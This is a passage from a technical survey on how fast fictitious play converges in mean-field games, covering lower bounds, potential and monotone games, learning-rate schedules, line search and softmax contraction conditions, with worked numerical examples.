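*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact pattern of play for rock-paper-scissors, which lets us calculate the effect. Suppose everybody starts with rock, and ties are broken in the order rock, paper, scissors. The best response is then paper for 3 iterations, scissors for 5, rock for 7, and so on. The runs get longer because each one builds up a lead that the next has to undo. After 900 iterations, the average contains rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. Rock earns (320 − 300)/900 ≈ 0.022 against this population and the averaged policy earns 0, so the exploitability is 0.022. In continuous time it would be 1/900 ≈ 0.001. At the end of every third run, the discrete value is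 exactly 2/(3√k) after k iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations.

Perrin and colleagues conjectured that exploitability is of order k^(−1/2) in all monotone games. They based this on two-player zero-sum games, for which Samuel Karlin had conjectured the same rate in 1959. Karlin's conjecture has since turned out to be false, even when the tie-breaking rule has no effect on play.

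Wang constructed a zero-sum game with 10 actions per player in which fictitious play converges no faster than k^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three groups, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors, and the players choose the tenth only in the first round. While they cycle through one group, the payoffs between groups make the next group more attractive, until they switch to it. By the time they return to the first group, play in the other two has almost cancelled the progress made there. The total that the best action would have earned against all past play grows like k^(2/3), compared with k^(1/2) in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and dividing by k gives the rate of k^(−1/3).

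In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number j from 2 upwards, a game with (j + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the distance from equilibrium after k iterations shrinks like k^(−1/j). They build each game from the previous one by keeping the old payoffs and adding actions that end each long stretch of play and restore the conditions for another. With 20 actions the rate is k^(−1/4), and with 76 it is k^(−1/8), at which halving the distance takes 256 times as many iterations. No ties occur after a prescribed first move. They also checked the construction in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

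Both papers study two-player games, but their examples are also monotone mean-field games with one decision. In each of them, the payoff matrix A satisfies A(x, y) = −A(y, x). If both players begin with the same action, they make the same choices from then on, and their shared average behaves exactly like the average of a population with reward g(x, μ) = Σᵧ A(x, y) μ(y). The monotonicity sum is

Σₓ Σᵧ (μ(x) − ν(x)) A(x, y) (μ(y) − ν(y)) = 0,

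because the terms for (x, y) and (y, x) cancel. The exploitability of the population is half the distance that Abernethy and colleagues measure. The conjecture for monotone mean-field games is therefore false too, and no single power of k bounds the exploitability in all of them.

These games are designed worst cases, in which the condition holds only with equality. When players do dislike crowds, the discrete algorithm can converge much faster. In the two-location game, consider the quantity k · (m − 0.7), where m is the average share at A after k iterations. If the quantity is negative, the best response is A and it rises by 0.3. If it is positive, the best response is B and it falls by 0.7. At zero, either can happen. Since the quantity starts at 0.3, it stays between −0.7 and 0.3. The average is therefore never more than 0.7/k from equilibrium, and exploitability is of order 1/k, the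 rate that Perrin and colleagues observed in the beach example. Abernethy and colleagues list as an open question which properties of a zero-sum game guarantee even the rate k^(−1/2).

### A discrete-time theorem

Hadikhanloo and Silva (2018) had already proved in *Finite mean field games* that the discrete algorithm converges in monotone games with finitely many states and time steps. Their players directly choose the probabilities of moving to each state, and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. The cost has a private part and a crowd part, as before, and the crowd part may not change abruptly with the distribution. The important extra assumption is that the best response is always unique.

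Their proof follows the gap φₖ between the average cost of the past policies and the cost of a best response, both against the average flow μ̄ᵏ. This is the exploitability of a population in which everybody draws one past policy at random and keeps it. Hadikhanloo and Silva show that

φₖ₊₁ − φₖ ≤ −φₖ/(k + 1) + εₖ/k.

The first term on the right corresponds to −E/s in continuous time, and the second is the error from taking finite steps. Up to a term that vanishes like 1/k, εₖ is proportional to the change in the best response from one iteration to the next. The average moves by at most a constant over k + 1, and a unique best response varies continuously with the average, so εₖ tends to zero. Multiplying the inequality through, we find that k · φₖ grows by at most 2εₖ per iteration. So φₖ is at most φ₁/k plus twice the average of the errors so far, and this bound tends to zero.

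The theorem shows that the average converges and that the successive best responses converge to the equilibrium policy. In the two-location game, the average converges but the best responses keep switching, so εₖ does not vanish and the theorem does not apply.

Hadikhanloo and Silva give an example that satisfies the assumption. If choosing the next place y with probability p(y) adds τ log p(y) to the cost, for some τ > 0, players do best by spreading their choices. The unique best response makes p(y) proportional to exp(−(K(x, y) + U(y))/τ), where K is the cost of the move and U(y) is the lowest expected cost from y onwards. They do not state a convergence rate, but in this example a small change in the average changes the best response by a proportional amount, so εₖ is of order 1/k and the same argument bounds φₖ by a multiple of (log k)/k.

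### The potential as a guide

Monotonicity rules out games in which people seek company, but many of these games have a potential. To see how it helps, we again take a finite game in which the crowd does not affect movement, with g(x, μ) = ∂G(μ)/∂μ(x). We can extend G to the whole game by adding up private rewards and potentials over time:

Φ(ρ) = Σₜ [Σₓ Σₐ ρₜ(x, a) ψ(x, a) + G(μₜ)].

The derivative of Φ with respect to ρₜ(x, a) is ψ(x, a) + g(x, μₜ), which is exactly the reward r(x, a, μₜ). If we move the average a fraction λ of the way towards a best response, then to first order Φ rises by λ times the difference between what the best response and the averaged policy earn. This difference is the exploitability E, so

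Φ(after) − Φ(before) ≥ λE − Cλ²,

where the constant C depends on how quickly the rewards change with the crowd. Fictitious play therefore climbs the potential whenever exploitability is large compared with the step.

In the two-location game, the potential is −0.01 − (m − 0.7)². It rises from −0.100 to −0.050 and −0.011 over the first three averages, then falls slightly to −0.0125 and −0.020 as the average passes the equilibrium and comes back. Each such loss is of order λ², so the losses have a finite sum when λ = 1/(k + 1).

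Because the potential has a maximum, adding up the inequality over all iterations shows that the sum of Eₖ/(k + 1) is finite. If E always stayed above some positive level, this sum would be infinite, so exploitability must come close to zero again and again. E changes by at most a constant over k in iteration k, so when k is large, a rise from, say, 0.05 to 0.1 takes at least a number of iterations proportional to k. Every such rise adds at least a fixed amount to the sum, so only finitely many can occur, and exploitability tends to zero.

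Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo use this reasoning for players who move in continuous space, adapting Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's proof for ordinary potential games. They work with costs, so their potential goes down. Instead of exploitability, they use aₖ, the average squared difference between the velocities in the latest best response and in the average. They show that the potential falls by at least a multiple of aₖ/k, apart from an error of order 1/k².

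This argument relies on individual noise, which keeps the population's density smooth. Without noise, many players can end up at the same point, and the density may not be smooth enough for the calculation. In that case, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo let players form beliefs about whole paths instead of densities. The algorithm assigns each starting point an optimal path and averages the resulting distributions over paths. A potential defined on these distributions replaces the first one.

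### Several equilibria

A potential game can have several equilibria, and the iterates are then not guaranteed to converge to one of them. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo prove that every cluster point of the iterates, meaning the limit of some subsequence, is an equilibrium. The iterates therefore get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria, but they could keep drifting along it. If the equilibrium is unique, for example because the game is also monotone, the whole sequence converges to it.

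The theorem also does not establish which equilibrium the players will reach, and it may be a bad one. Suppose the reward is 2m at A and 1 − m at B, where m is the share of players at A. Everybody being at A is an equilibrium in which each player earns 2, and everybody being at B is one in which each earns 1. If m starts at 0.3, the reward is 0.6 at A and 0.7 at B, so everyone chooses B. The share at A then falls further, B remains the best response, and the players end up earning half of what they could have. The potential m² + (1 − m)²/2 has a local maximum of 0.5 at m = 0, but its highest value is 1, at m = 1.

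The proof gives no convergence rate. For ordinary potential games with finitely many players, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* cites an exponential worst case, so a potential alone does not make fictitious play practical.

### Costs that depend on other players' actions

In the results so far, players react only to where others are. If costs also depend on what others are doing, as in the trading example, a player's cost may not separate into a private part and a crowd part. Meynard's *Learning controls in mean field games* proves convergence for potential games of this type when the learning rule averages controls instead of distributions. The result allows common noise and does not require the game to be monotone.

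Let ‖αᵏ − ᾱᵏ‖ be the distance between the best response at iteration k and the average control, computed as the square root of the expected squared difference over the whole game. Meynard shows that one iteration changes the potential, which is again a cost, by at most

(−c λₖ + C(1 + T) λₖ²) · ‖αᵏ − ᾱᵏ‖².

Here c measures how strongly the cost curves upwards in a player's own control, C depends on how sensitive the costs are to the population, and T is the horizon. Once λₖ is below c/(C(1 + T)), the bracket is negative and the potential can no longer rise. A longer horizon may delay this point. If the learning rates sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/(k + 1), the distance between the best response and the average tends to zero.

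The potential falls only because averaging two paths does not raise the cost. This property follows from the convexity assumption that ruled out the lake. Convexity also makes the best response unique, so it changes only gradually between iterations. Meynard's theorem allows small departures from convexity if the horizon is short enough. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo's theorem does not require convexity in position, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

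With common noise, the limit is harder to describe. A control can depend on the entire history of the noise, and successive controls may do so in increasingly complicated ways, so that no subsequence converges to an ordinary control. Meynard therefore considers the joint probability distribution of the noise, the population's flow and the players' controls. Subsequences of these joint distributions converge if the starting positions are not too widely spread, and every limit is an equilibrium in a relaxed sense. No player can gain on average by deviating, but the population's behaviour may remain random even when the common noise is known.

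If the potential is jointly convex in the players' positions and controls, and strongly convex in the controls, there is only one equilibrium. Meynard proves that the best responses then converge to the equilibrium control itself, even with common noise. The distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant times ‖αᵏ − ᾱᵏ‖. Players can compute ‖αᵏ − ᾱᵏ‖ without knowing the equilibrium, but they also need the constant to get an error bound.

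## How the learning-rate schedule sets the speed

In continuous time, the learning rate changes how fast the average moves but not the path it takes. The classical equation is dμ̄/ds = (β − μ̄)/s, where β is the flow of the current best response. If we replace s by u = ln s, it becomes

dμ̄/du = β − μ̄,

which is the equation for a constant rate. Both versions pass through the same distributions in the same order. In monotone games, the bound E(1)/s that Perrin and colleagues proved becomes E(1) · e⁻ᵘ, so exploitability falls exponentially on one clock and like 1/s on the other.

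In the discrete algorithm, each iteration moves the clock u forward by about λₖ. The classical rates add up to about 6.5 after 1,000 iterations, while a constant rate of 0.1 reaches that total in 65. If the rates shrink too quickly, u approaches a finite limit. With λₖ = 1/(k + 1)², for example, the first flow always keeps at least half of the weight, however bad a forecast it was.

The proof in *Learning controls in mean field games* places each iterate at the time given by the sum of the learning rates so far and joins the points with straight lines. It assumes that the rates sum to infinity, so this time grows without bound, and that their squares have a finite sum, which limits the total error from taking finite steps.

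If finite steps did not overshoot the equilibrium, we would always choose a large rate.

### A constant rate of 0.1

In the two-location game, a share m = 0.7 of the players is at A in equilibrium. With a constant rate of 0.1, m changes to 0.9m + 0.1 when A is the best response and to 0.9m when B is. Starting from m = 1, the next shares are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.690 and 0.721. A step up from just below 0.7 ends just below 0.73, and a step down from just above 0.7 ends just above 0.63, so once m is between 0.63 and 0.73, it stays in that range.

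The shares don't converge within this band. They approach a repeating cycle of 0.701, 0.631 and 0.668, with exploitabilities of 0.002, 0.051 and 0.021. The mean share over the cycle is 2/3 instead of the equilibrium share of 0.7, because A is the best response in two out of every three iterations.

For a constant rate λ, the band runs from 0.7 − 0.7λ to 0.7 + 0.3λ. A rate of 0.01 narrows the band to 0.693–0.703, but the share takes 36 iterations to reach it from m = 1, compared with 3 at a rate of 0.1. The classical schedule avoids this trade-off by starting with large steps and shrinking them.

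### Fictitious play as the Frank-Wolfe method

For potential games, we can calculate the effect of a schedule using the Frank-Wolfe (or conditional gradient) method, a standard optimisation method that maximises a concave function or minimises a convex function over a convex set. At each iteration, it replaces the function by its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point of the set where this approximation is highest (or lowest, when minimising), and moves a fraction λₖ of the way there.

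Let ρₜ(x, a) again be the share of players who are at x and take action a at time t, and let Φ(ρ) be the potential of the whole game. If the crowd does not affect movement, the possible values of ρ form a convex set, because they only have to satisfy the linear equations

Σₐ ρₜ₊₁(x′, a) = Σₓ Σₐ p(x′ | x, a) ρₜ(x, a)

together with the initial distribution. The derivative of Φ with respect to ρₜ(x, a) is the reward r(x, a, μ̄ₜ). Maximising the linear approximation therefore means maximising

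Σₜ Σₓ Σₐ ρₜ(x, a) r(x, a, μ̄ₜ)

with μ̄ held fixed, which is the best-response problem of a single player. Moving a fraction λₖ of the way to the answer is the averaging step, so the two algorithms are identical.

The usual measure of progress in the Frank-Wolfe method is how much the linear approximation of the objective could still improve. In the game, this amount is the exploitability.

Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, extend this equivalence to players who choose velocities in continuous space. They credit another group with recently pointing it out for games with a discrete structure. Players move with individual noise, and their costs can depend on the density of the crowd or on a price that responds to everybody's movements.

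In the continuous model, Bonnans and colleagues make the problem convex by describing behaviour with the density m and the product w = mv of density and velocity. The cost of moving is then m · L(w/m), where L(v) is the cost of velocity v. This cost is convex but not always differentiable, and replacing it with a linear approximation would change the problem each player solves. They therefore modify the method to linearise only the crowd's part of the potential, leaving the movement cost as it is. The finite game above needs no such change because the private part of its potential is already linear in ρ.

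### The potential gap from one iteration to the next

Suppose Φ is concave, which makes the game both potential and monotone. Let Φ* be its maximum and eₖ = Φ* − Φ(ρ̄ᵏ) the potential gap after k iterations. We already know that a step of size λₖ raises the potential by at least λₖEₖ − Cλₖ², where Eₖ is the exploitability, so

eₖ₊₁ ≤ eₖ − λₖEₖ + Cλₖ².

A concave function lies below its linear approximations. The most that the potential can still rise is therefore no more than the most that its linear approximation can rise, which means eₖ ≤ Eₖ. Substituting this gives

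eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − λₖ) eₖ + Cλₖ².

The first term shrinks the old gap, and the second is the error from taking a finite step. We can solve the recursion for different schedules.

For λₖ = 1/(k + 1), multiplying by k + 1 gives

(k + 1) eₖ₊₁ ≤ k eₖ + C/(k + 1).

Summing these inequalities from the first iteration gives eₖ ≤ (e₁ + C ln k)/k. The logarithm appears because the sum of the errors C/(k + 1) diverges.

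For λₖ = 2/(k + 2), we multiply by (k + 1)(k + 2) and find that

(k + 1)(k + 2) eₖ₊₁ ≤ k(k + 1) eₖ + 4C.

The quantity k(k + 1)eₖ starts at zero and grows by at most 4C per iteration, so eₖ ≤ 4C/(k + 1), with no logarithmic factor. This schedule gives the i-th best response a weight proportional to i instead of weighting all responses equally. After 100 iterations, the first 50 responses together carry about 25% of the total weight, so early mistakes matter less.

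For a constant rate λ, the recursion gives

eₖ ≤ (1 − λ)ᵏ e₀ + Cλ.

The effect of the starting point decays exponentially, but the bound never falls below Cλ. Halving this minimum requires halving λ, which roughly doubles the time needed to approach it.

We can turn these results into bounds on exploitability because no step can raise the potential by more than eₖ. Hence λEₖ − Cλ² ≤ eₖ for every λ between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = √(eₖ/C), which is possible once the gap is small enough, gives Eₖ ≤ 2√(C eₖ).

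Bonnans and colleagues use the same steps in their continuous model. With the rate 2/(k + 2), they prove that the potential gap is of order 1/k and exploitability is of order 1/√k. With the classical rate, the orders are (ln k)/k and √((ln k)/k). They also prove that the density, velocities, prices and value function approach their equilibrium values at the same rate as the exploitability bound. The proof uses the strong convexity of the movement cost, which makes the potential gap at least a constant times the squared distance between the velocities and their equilibrium values.

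For games with a concave potential, these bounds rule out the very slow convergence described in the previous section. The examples in that section were monotone but had no potential.

The bounds describe the worst case, so they do not always rank schedules correctly. In the two-location game, the classical average is within 0.7/k of the equilibrium, while the best general bound of this kind for 2/(k + 2) is 1.4/(k + 1). Although 2/(k + 2) is faster in theory, it can be about twice as far from the equilibrium here because its steps are nearly twice as large.

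The bound for a constant rate is also loose in this game. The potential gap is (m − 0.7)² and C = 1, so for λ = 0.1 the floor is 0.1, but the largest gap inside the band is 0.07² = 0.0049. Near the equilibrium, exploitability is roughly proportional to the distance |m − 0.7|, while the gap is the square of that distance. Replacing Eₖ by eₖ in the recursion therefore leaves out most of the improvement from each step.

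### Why smooth best responses allow faster rates

In the two-location game, the steps must shrink because the best response always puts everyone at one location, however close the average is to 0.7. In other games, the best response approaches the average near equilibrium, so the error from finite steps shrinks even if the step size doesn't.

For example, suppose each trader chooses an amount v to buy. A unit is worth 1, its price is 1.5 times the average purchase v̄, and handling the purchase costs ½v². The reward is v − 1.5v̄v − ½v², so the best response is v = 1 − 1.5v̄ and the equilibrium is v̄ = 0.4. If everyone buys the average amount after each update, an update with learning rate λ multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − 2.5λ. With λ = 1, this factor is −1.5 and the purchases swing more widely after each update. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.75 and they converge exponentially. The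 classical schedule converges faster here than its general bound guarantees, because the distance falls like k^(−2.5).

When both schedules start from v̄ = 0, the classical one reaches a distance of 0.0004 after ten iterations, compared with 0.03 for the constant rate. The constant rate overtakes it before iteration 40. At iteration 100, the distance is about 10⁻⁶ for the classical schedule and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for the constant rate.

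Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, a later paper with the same title, prove that many continuous games behave this way. The key step is to replace the error Cλ² with Cλ²σ, where σ is the exploitability. The squared-step error is proportional to the squared distance between the best response and the average. Earlier proofs bounded this squared distance by a constant, but Lavigne and Pfeiffer bound it by a multiple of the exploitability, in two steps.

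The movement cost is strongly convex in velocity, so a player whose total cost is within σ of the minimum must move at nearly the optimal velocity. The squared difference between the player's velocity and the optimal one, averaged over the population, is at most a constant times σ. Individual noise ensures that similar velocities produce similar densities. The proof also assumes that costs and prices change at most in proportion to changes in the population's behaviour. Together, these assumptions imply that if players have little to gain from deviating, the whole best-response flow is close to the average.

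This fails in the two-location game. At m = 0.699, the exploitability is only about 0.0006, but the best response is a share of 1, which is 0.301 away.

With the smaller error, the potential gap satisfies

eₖ₊₁ ≤ eₖ − λₖσₖ + Cλₖ²σₖ.

Choosing a step of 1/(2C) in this inequality shows that σₖ is at most 4C times eₖ, because the potential cannot improve by more than eₖ. We also have eₖ ≤ σₖ as before. After increasing C if necessary,

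eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − λₖ + Cλₖ²) eₖ.

Every term on the right is now proportional to the gap, so there is no floor. Multiplying over all iterations gives Lavigne and Pfeiffer's general bound,

eₖ₊₁ ≤ e₀ · exp(−Σ λⱼ + C Σ λⱼ²),

where both sums run from j = 0 to k. The first sum is the clock from the start of this section, and the second is the price of taking finite steps.

For the schedule p/(k + p), the first sum grows like p ln k and the second is at most 2p. The gap is therefore of order k⁻ᵖ, where p can be any positive number. Setting p = 1 gives a rate of 1/k for classical fictitious play, for which Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo had proved convergence without a rate. However, the bound also contains the constant pᵖ · exp(2Cp), which grows quickly with p. With C = 1, it is about 7 for p = 1, 218 for p = 2 and 69 million for p = 5. A larger p eventually gives a smaller gap, but the first steps are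 close to 1 and may widen the gap considerably.

With schedules that decay more slowly, such as (k + 1)^(−α) with α between 0 and 1, the gap eventually shrinks faster than any power of 1/k, because the sum of the rates grows like k^(1−α). A constant rate λ below 1/C is faster still and shrinks the gap by at least a fixed factor at each iteration. The error then falls exponentially, which optimisers call linear convergence. However, C is usually unknown, and the method may not converge if the constant rate is too large.

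Lavigne and Pfeiffer expect their argument to work for games with finitely many states if the running cost is strongly convex. They expect only a slower rate for games without individual noise. They also warn that the algorithm may fail to converge if the potential is not convex in their cost formulation, and that costs that depend on the density at a single point may be difficult to analyse.

Meynard's theorem for averaged controls does not require this convexity in the population, but it requires the squared rates to have a finite sum, which rules out a constant λ. The inequality used to prove the theorem still applies to small constant rates. If λ is below c/(C(1 + T)), each iteration lowers the potential by at least a fixed multiple of ‖αᵏ − ᾱᵏ‖². Since the potential is bounded below, these squared distances have a finite sum and therefore tend to zero. Meynard notes that the bounds no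 longer depend on the horizon T if the costs are also strongly convex in position.

### Choosing the rate during the run

A line search tests how far to move at each iteration, so it doesn't require knowing C in advance. Lavigne and Pfeiffer prove linear convergence for three ways of choosing the step.

The first finds the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the best potential on the line between the average and the best response. Golden-section search can approximate this λ by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains it. In the two-location game, an exact search starting from m = 1 gives λ = 0.3 and reaches the equilibrium in one iteration. One iteration is enough here because the game has only two locations, so every possible distribution lies on the same line.

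Backtracking starts with a step of λ = 1 and multiplies it by a fixed factor below 1, such as 0.9, until the step lowers the potential cost by at least cλσₖ, with c between 0 and 1. The proof shows that every small enough step passes this test, so the accepted steps never become arbitrarily small and the number of attempts per iteration stays bounded.

The last rule sets the step size λ with a formula. If Dₖ bounds the squared-step error, the improvement λσₖ − Dₖλ² is largest at λ = σₖ/(2Dₖ), or at λ = 1 if this value exceeds 1. The rule needs no search, but calculating Dₖ requires knowing how strongly costs and prices react to the population.

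All three rules add little work because they reuse the best response already computed. Testing another λ only requires evaluating the potential at a different mixture of the same two flows.

Lavigne and Pfeiffer compared the schedules in a game on a two-dimensional torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Players wanted to finish near the centre, and paid a price equal to ten times the population's average velocity. This made moving with the crowd expensive, so in equilibrium some players took the longer way round, across an edge. The table shows how many seconds each schedule took to bring exploitability below each of two targets.

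| Learning rate | Exploitability ≤ 0.001 | Exploitability ≤ 0.0001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1/(k + 1) | 345.8 | 3,379.4 |
| 2/(k + 2) | 27.4 | 85.3 |
| 5/(k + 5) | 11.1 | 17.0 |
| 10/(k + 10) | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| (k + 1)^(−0.9) | 42.5 | 132.4 |
| (k + 1)^(−0.6) | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Backtracking | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| Exploitability formula | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Golden-section search | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The times agree well with the theory. If exploitability falls like k⁻ᵖ, reducing it tenfold should take 10^(1/p) times as long, or 10, 3.2 and 1.6 times as long for p = 1, 2 and 5. The measured ratios are 9.8, 3.1 and 1.5. Golden-section search reached the stricter target about 1,500 times faster than the classical schedule, and a more precise search for the best step did not help. Even smaller values of α in (k + 1)^(−α) performed much worse within 250 iterations. The quadratic movement costs and linear price make this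 a favourable example, so we shouldn't expect the same speed-up in games where best responses jump.

### Games without a potential

If a game has no potential, we cannot use the potential gap to measure progress or choose a step size. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence Analysis and Acceleration of Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, instead use exploitability, which they call the gain of the best response. For monotone games in continuous space with individual noise, they prove that exploitability acts as a Lyapunov function for the discrete-time algorithm. Perrin and colleagues had proved a similar result only in continuous time.

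The analysis begins by comparing the best responses to two forecasts. If the second forecast makes some places less desirable, its best response tends to put fewer people there. In a monotone game, these tend to be the places where the second forecast predicts a larger crowd, so the two best responses differ in roughly the opposite direction from the forecasts. When one forecast is the equilibrium, the other forecast and its best response lie on opposite sides of it. Moving the average all the way to the best response can therefore cause endless oscillation, while moving it part of the way brings it closer to equilibrium.

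To see how this leads to a rate, let f(μ) be the crowd's contribution to costs, and let ⟨f, μ⟩ be the sum of f times μ over all places and times. Suppose a step changes the average from μ̄ to μ̄′ and the best-response flow from β to β′. The new exploitability E′ satisfies

E′ ≤ (1 − λ)E − ((1 − λ)/λ) · ⟨f(μ̄′) − f(μ̄), μ̄′ − μ̄⟩ + ⟨f(μ̄′) − f(μ̄), β − β′⟩.

If costs stayed the same, only the first term would remain. Monotonicity makes the second term zero or negative. The last term, the error from taking a finite step, is the product of the change in costs and the change in the best response. Hadikhanloo and Silva also had to control changes in the best response in their proof for finite games, but their assumptions ensured only that these changes tend to zero.

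Yu and colleagues obtain a stronger estimate from a property called directional strong convexity. The movement cost m · L(w/m) is not strongly convex in every direction, because it doubles when density and movement both double. However, two different flows with the same initial distribution must have different velocities somewhere, and the cost therefore curves upwards on the line between them. If κ measures this curvature between the average and its best response, then

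(κ/2) · ‖β − μ̄‖² ≤ E.

A step changes the average by λ(β − μ̄). If costs vary smoothly with the population, they change by at most a constant times λ‖β − μ̄‖, and so does the best response. The error is therefore at most a constant times λ²‖β − μ̄‖², and the curvature bound turns this into a constant times λ²E. We arrive at

E′ ≤ (1 − λ + Cλ²)E,

which has the same form as Lavigne and Pfeiffer's recursion, with exploitability in place of the potential gap. A small constant rate again gives linear convergence, provided that κ stays above some positive number throughout the run. Rock-paper-scissors does not satisfy the assumptions because its rewards are linear in the players' choices and its best responses jump.

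Yu and colleagues also choose the rate by a backtracking line search, which looks for the largest feasible weight at each iteration and does not require a potential. Testing a weight may take more computation than in a potential game. If the test is based on exploitability, each weight tried requires solving another control problem, because calculating the exploitability of a proposed average requires the best response to that average.

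A second way to save time is to start with a coarse grid in space and time. Best responses depend on costs at the end of the game and population flows depend on the initial distribution, so information has to travel across the whole time interval in both directions, which takes less work on a coarse grid. Yu and colleagues run fictitious play there until the error is comparable to the grid spacing, then use the result as the starting flow on a finer grid, and repeat. Their numerical scheme also adds a small amount of artificial noise, proportional to the grid spacing, to stabilise games that have no noise of their own.

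Grids become impractical when the state has many dimensions, so Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching*, represent the population by simulated particles and train a neural network to reproduce the particles' velocities. A full best response requires too much computation, so they look for a better response close to the current behaviour, which limits the size of each step without averaging. They prove linear convergence only when the crowd does not affect costs, and under additional convexity assumptions. Their experiments include a game without a potential, but the theorem does not give a rate for it.

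### Rates by schedule

In the table, "smooth" means that costs change at most in proportion to changes in the population's behaviour. All rows assume that the horizon is finite, that best responses are exact, and that the population does not affect how players move.

| Schedule | Assumptions | Quantity bounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(k + 1) | Smooth concave potential | Potential gap | (ln k)/k |
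| 1/(k + 1) | Smooth concave potential | Exploitability | √((ln k)/k) |
| 2/(k + 2) | Smooth concave potential | Potential gap | 1/k |
| 2/(k + 2) | Smooth concave potential | Exploitability | 1/√k |
| Constant λ | Smooth concave potential | Potential gap | (1 − λ)ᵏ plus a floor proportional to λ |
| p/(k + p) | Smooth concave potential, individual noise, strongly convex movement cost | Potential gap and exploitability | k⁻ᵖ |
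| Small constant λ or line search | Smooth concave potential, individual noise, strongly convex movement cost | Potential gap and exploitability | Linear |
| Small constant λ | Smooth monotone costs, individual noise, curvature κ bounded away from zero; no potential needed | Exploitability | Linear |
| Rates with infinite sum and finite sum of squares, averaging controls | Smooth potential, costs convex in position and strongly convex in control | Distance between best-response and average controls | Tends to zero, no rate given |

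## Contraction and smoothing as another route to convergence

The proofs so far require the game to be monotone or to have a potential. Another guarantee requires neither and uses the map Γ(μ) = M(BR(μ)), which takes a forecast of the population to the flow that results when everybody best-responds to it. If Γ shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by at least a fixed factor, iterating it converges to the game's only equilibrium without averaging.

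### When plain repetition converges

Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for a finite horizon. Suppose that changing the forecast by a distance d changes the best-response policy by at most c₁d, and that changing the policy by d changes the resulting flow by at most c₂d. If κ = c₁c₂ is below 1, Γ is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives

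distance(μᵏ, μ*) ≤ κᵏ · distance(μ⁰, μ*),

where μ* is the equilibrium flow. It does not matter whether players like or dislike crowds, only how strongly they react to them. The crowd may also affect how people move, which the proofs for monotone games did not allow.

For example, suppose the price in the trading game is half the average purchase v̄, instead of 1.5 times. The best response is then v = 1 − 0.5v̄, and the equilibrium is v̄ = 2/3. Each repetition of the best response halves the distance from equilibrium, so starting from v̄ = 0, ten repetitions leave an error of 0.0007. Ten updates of classical fictitious play leave an error of 0.011, because the distance after k updates shrinks roughly as k^(−1.5). With the original price, plain repetition diverges, so averaging is necessary.

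Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2019), in *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games*, derive an explicit contraction condition for stationary games with finitely many states and continuous actions. They assume that costs curve upwards in a player's own action, so that the best response is unique and changes gradually. Among other things, their condition requires K₁ to be below 2/3, where K₁ bounds how much the next-state probabilities differ between any two states. The next-state distributions from any two states must therefore overlap by more than two thirds. On the seven-place beach, people at places 0 and 6 cannot reach the same place in one step, so the condition fails however weak the crowd effect is. Anahtarci and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a contraction is restrictive. They say that other iterative methods could compute the equilibrium under weaker conditions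 when the model is known, but that their proof for learning from data depends on the contraction.

### Why best responses jump in finite games

With finitely many actions, the difficulty is more basic because the best response can jump. In the two-location game, everyone goes to A if the forecast share at A is 0.699, and everyone goes to B if it is 0.701. Changing the forecast by 0.002 therefore changes the response by 1, and the ratio is even larger for closer forecasts on either side of 0.7.

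Cui and Koeppl prove that this happens in every finite game where Γ is not constant, if the rule for choosing a best response selects from a finite set of policies. Such a rule can produce only finitely many flows, so any two different flows are at least some minimum distance apart. If two forecasts lead to different flows, the flow must jump by at least that distance somewhere on the line between the forecasts, so no bound of the form c · d can hold.

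Magnino and colleagues prove a related lemma that if the best response is always unique and varies continuously with the population, it must be constant. A unique best response is deterministic, since a player would mix two actions only if both were optimal. The seven-place beach has 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic stationary policies, and a continuous map cannot move from one to another without passing through mixed policies.

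Magnino and colleagues could still construct a contractive test game, with two places, a cost C for switching and a crowding penalty αμ(x). If C > α/(1 − γ), switching costs more than a player could ever gain by avoiding the crowd, so everybody always stays put, wherever the crowd is.

Repetition can converge without a contraction. In the earlier game where players like company, it moves m from 0.6 to its equilibrium value of 1 in one step.

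### Softmax responses

Regularisation removes the jumps by making it costly to choose one action with certainty. Cui and Koeppl subtract τ log(π(a | x)/q(a | x)) from the reward, where q is a reference policy that gives every action positive probability, and τ > 0 is the temperature. With a uniform q, this amounts to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. The unique best response is the softmax policy

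πₜ(a | x) = qₜ(a | x) exp(Qₜ(x, a)/τ) / Σ_b qₜ(b | x) exp(Qₜ(x, b)/τ).

With a uniform q, an action worth τ more than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Backward induction still gives Q, but the maximum over next actions becomes the smooth expression τ log Σ_b qₜ₊₁(b | x′) exp(Qₜ₊₁(x′, b)/τ). A simpler variant, the Boltzmann policy, computes Q with the ordinary maximum and smooths only the choice of action. The two policies are the same when players make a single decision.

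Small changes in the population now cause proportionally small changes in the policy, with a constant that grows like 1/τ. Cui and Koeppl prove that the smoothed version of Γ is a contraction if rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the population and

τ > |A|(|A| − 1) K_Q K_M q_max² / (2 q_min²).

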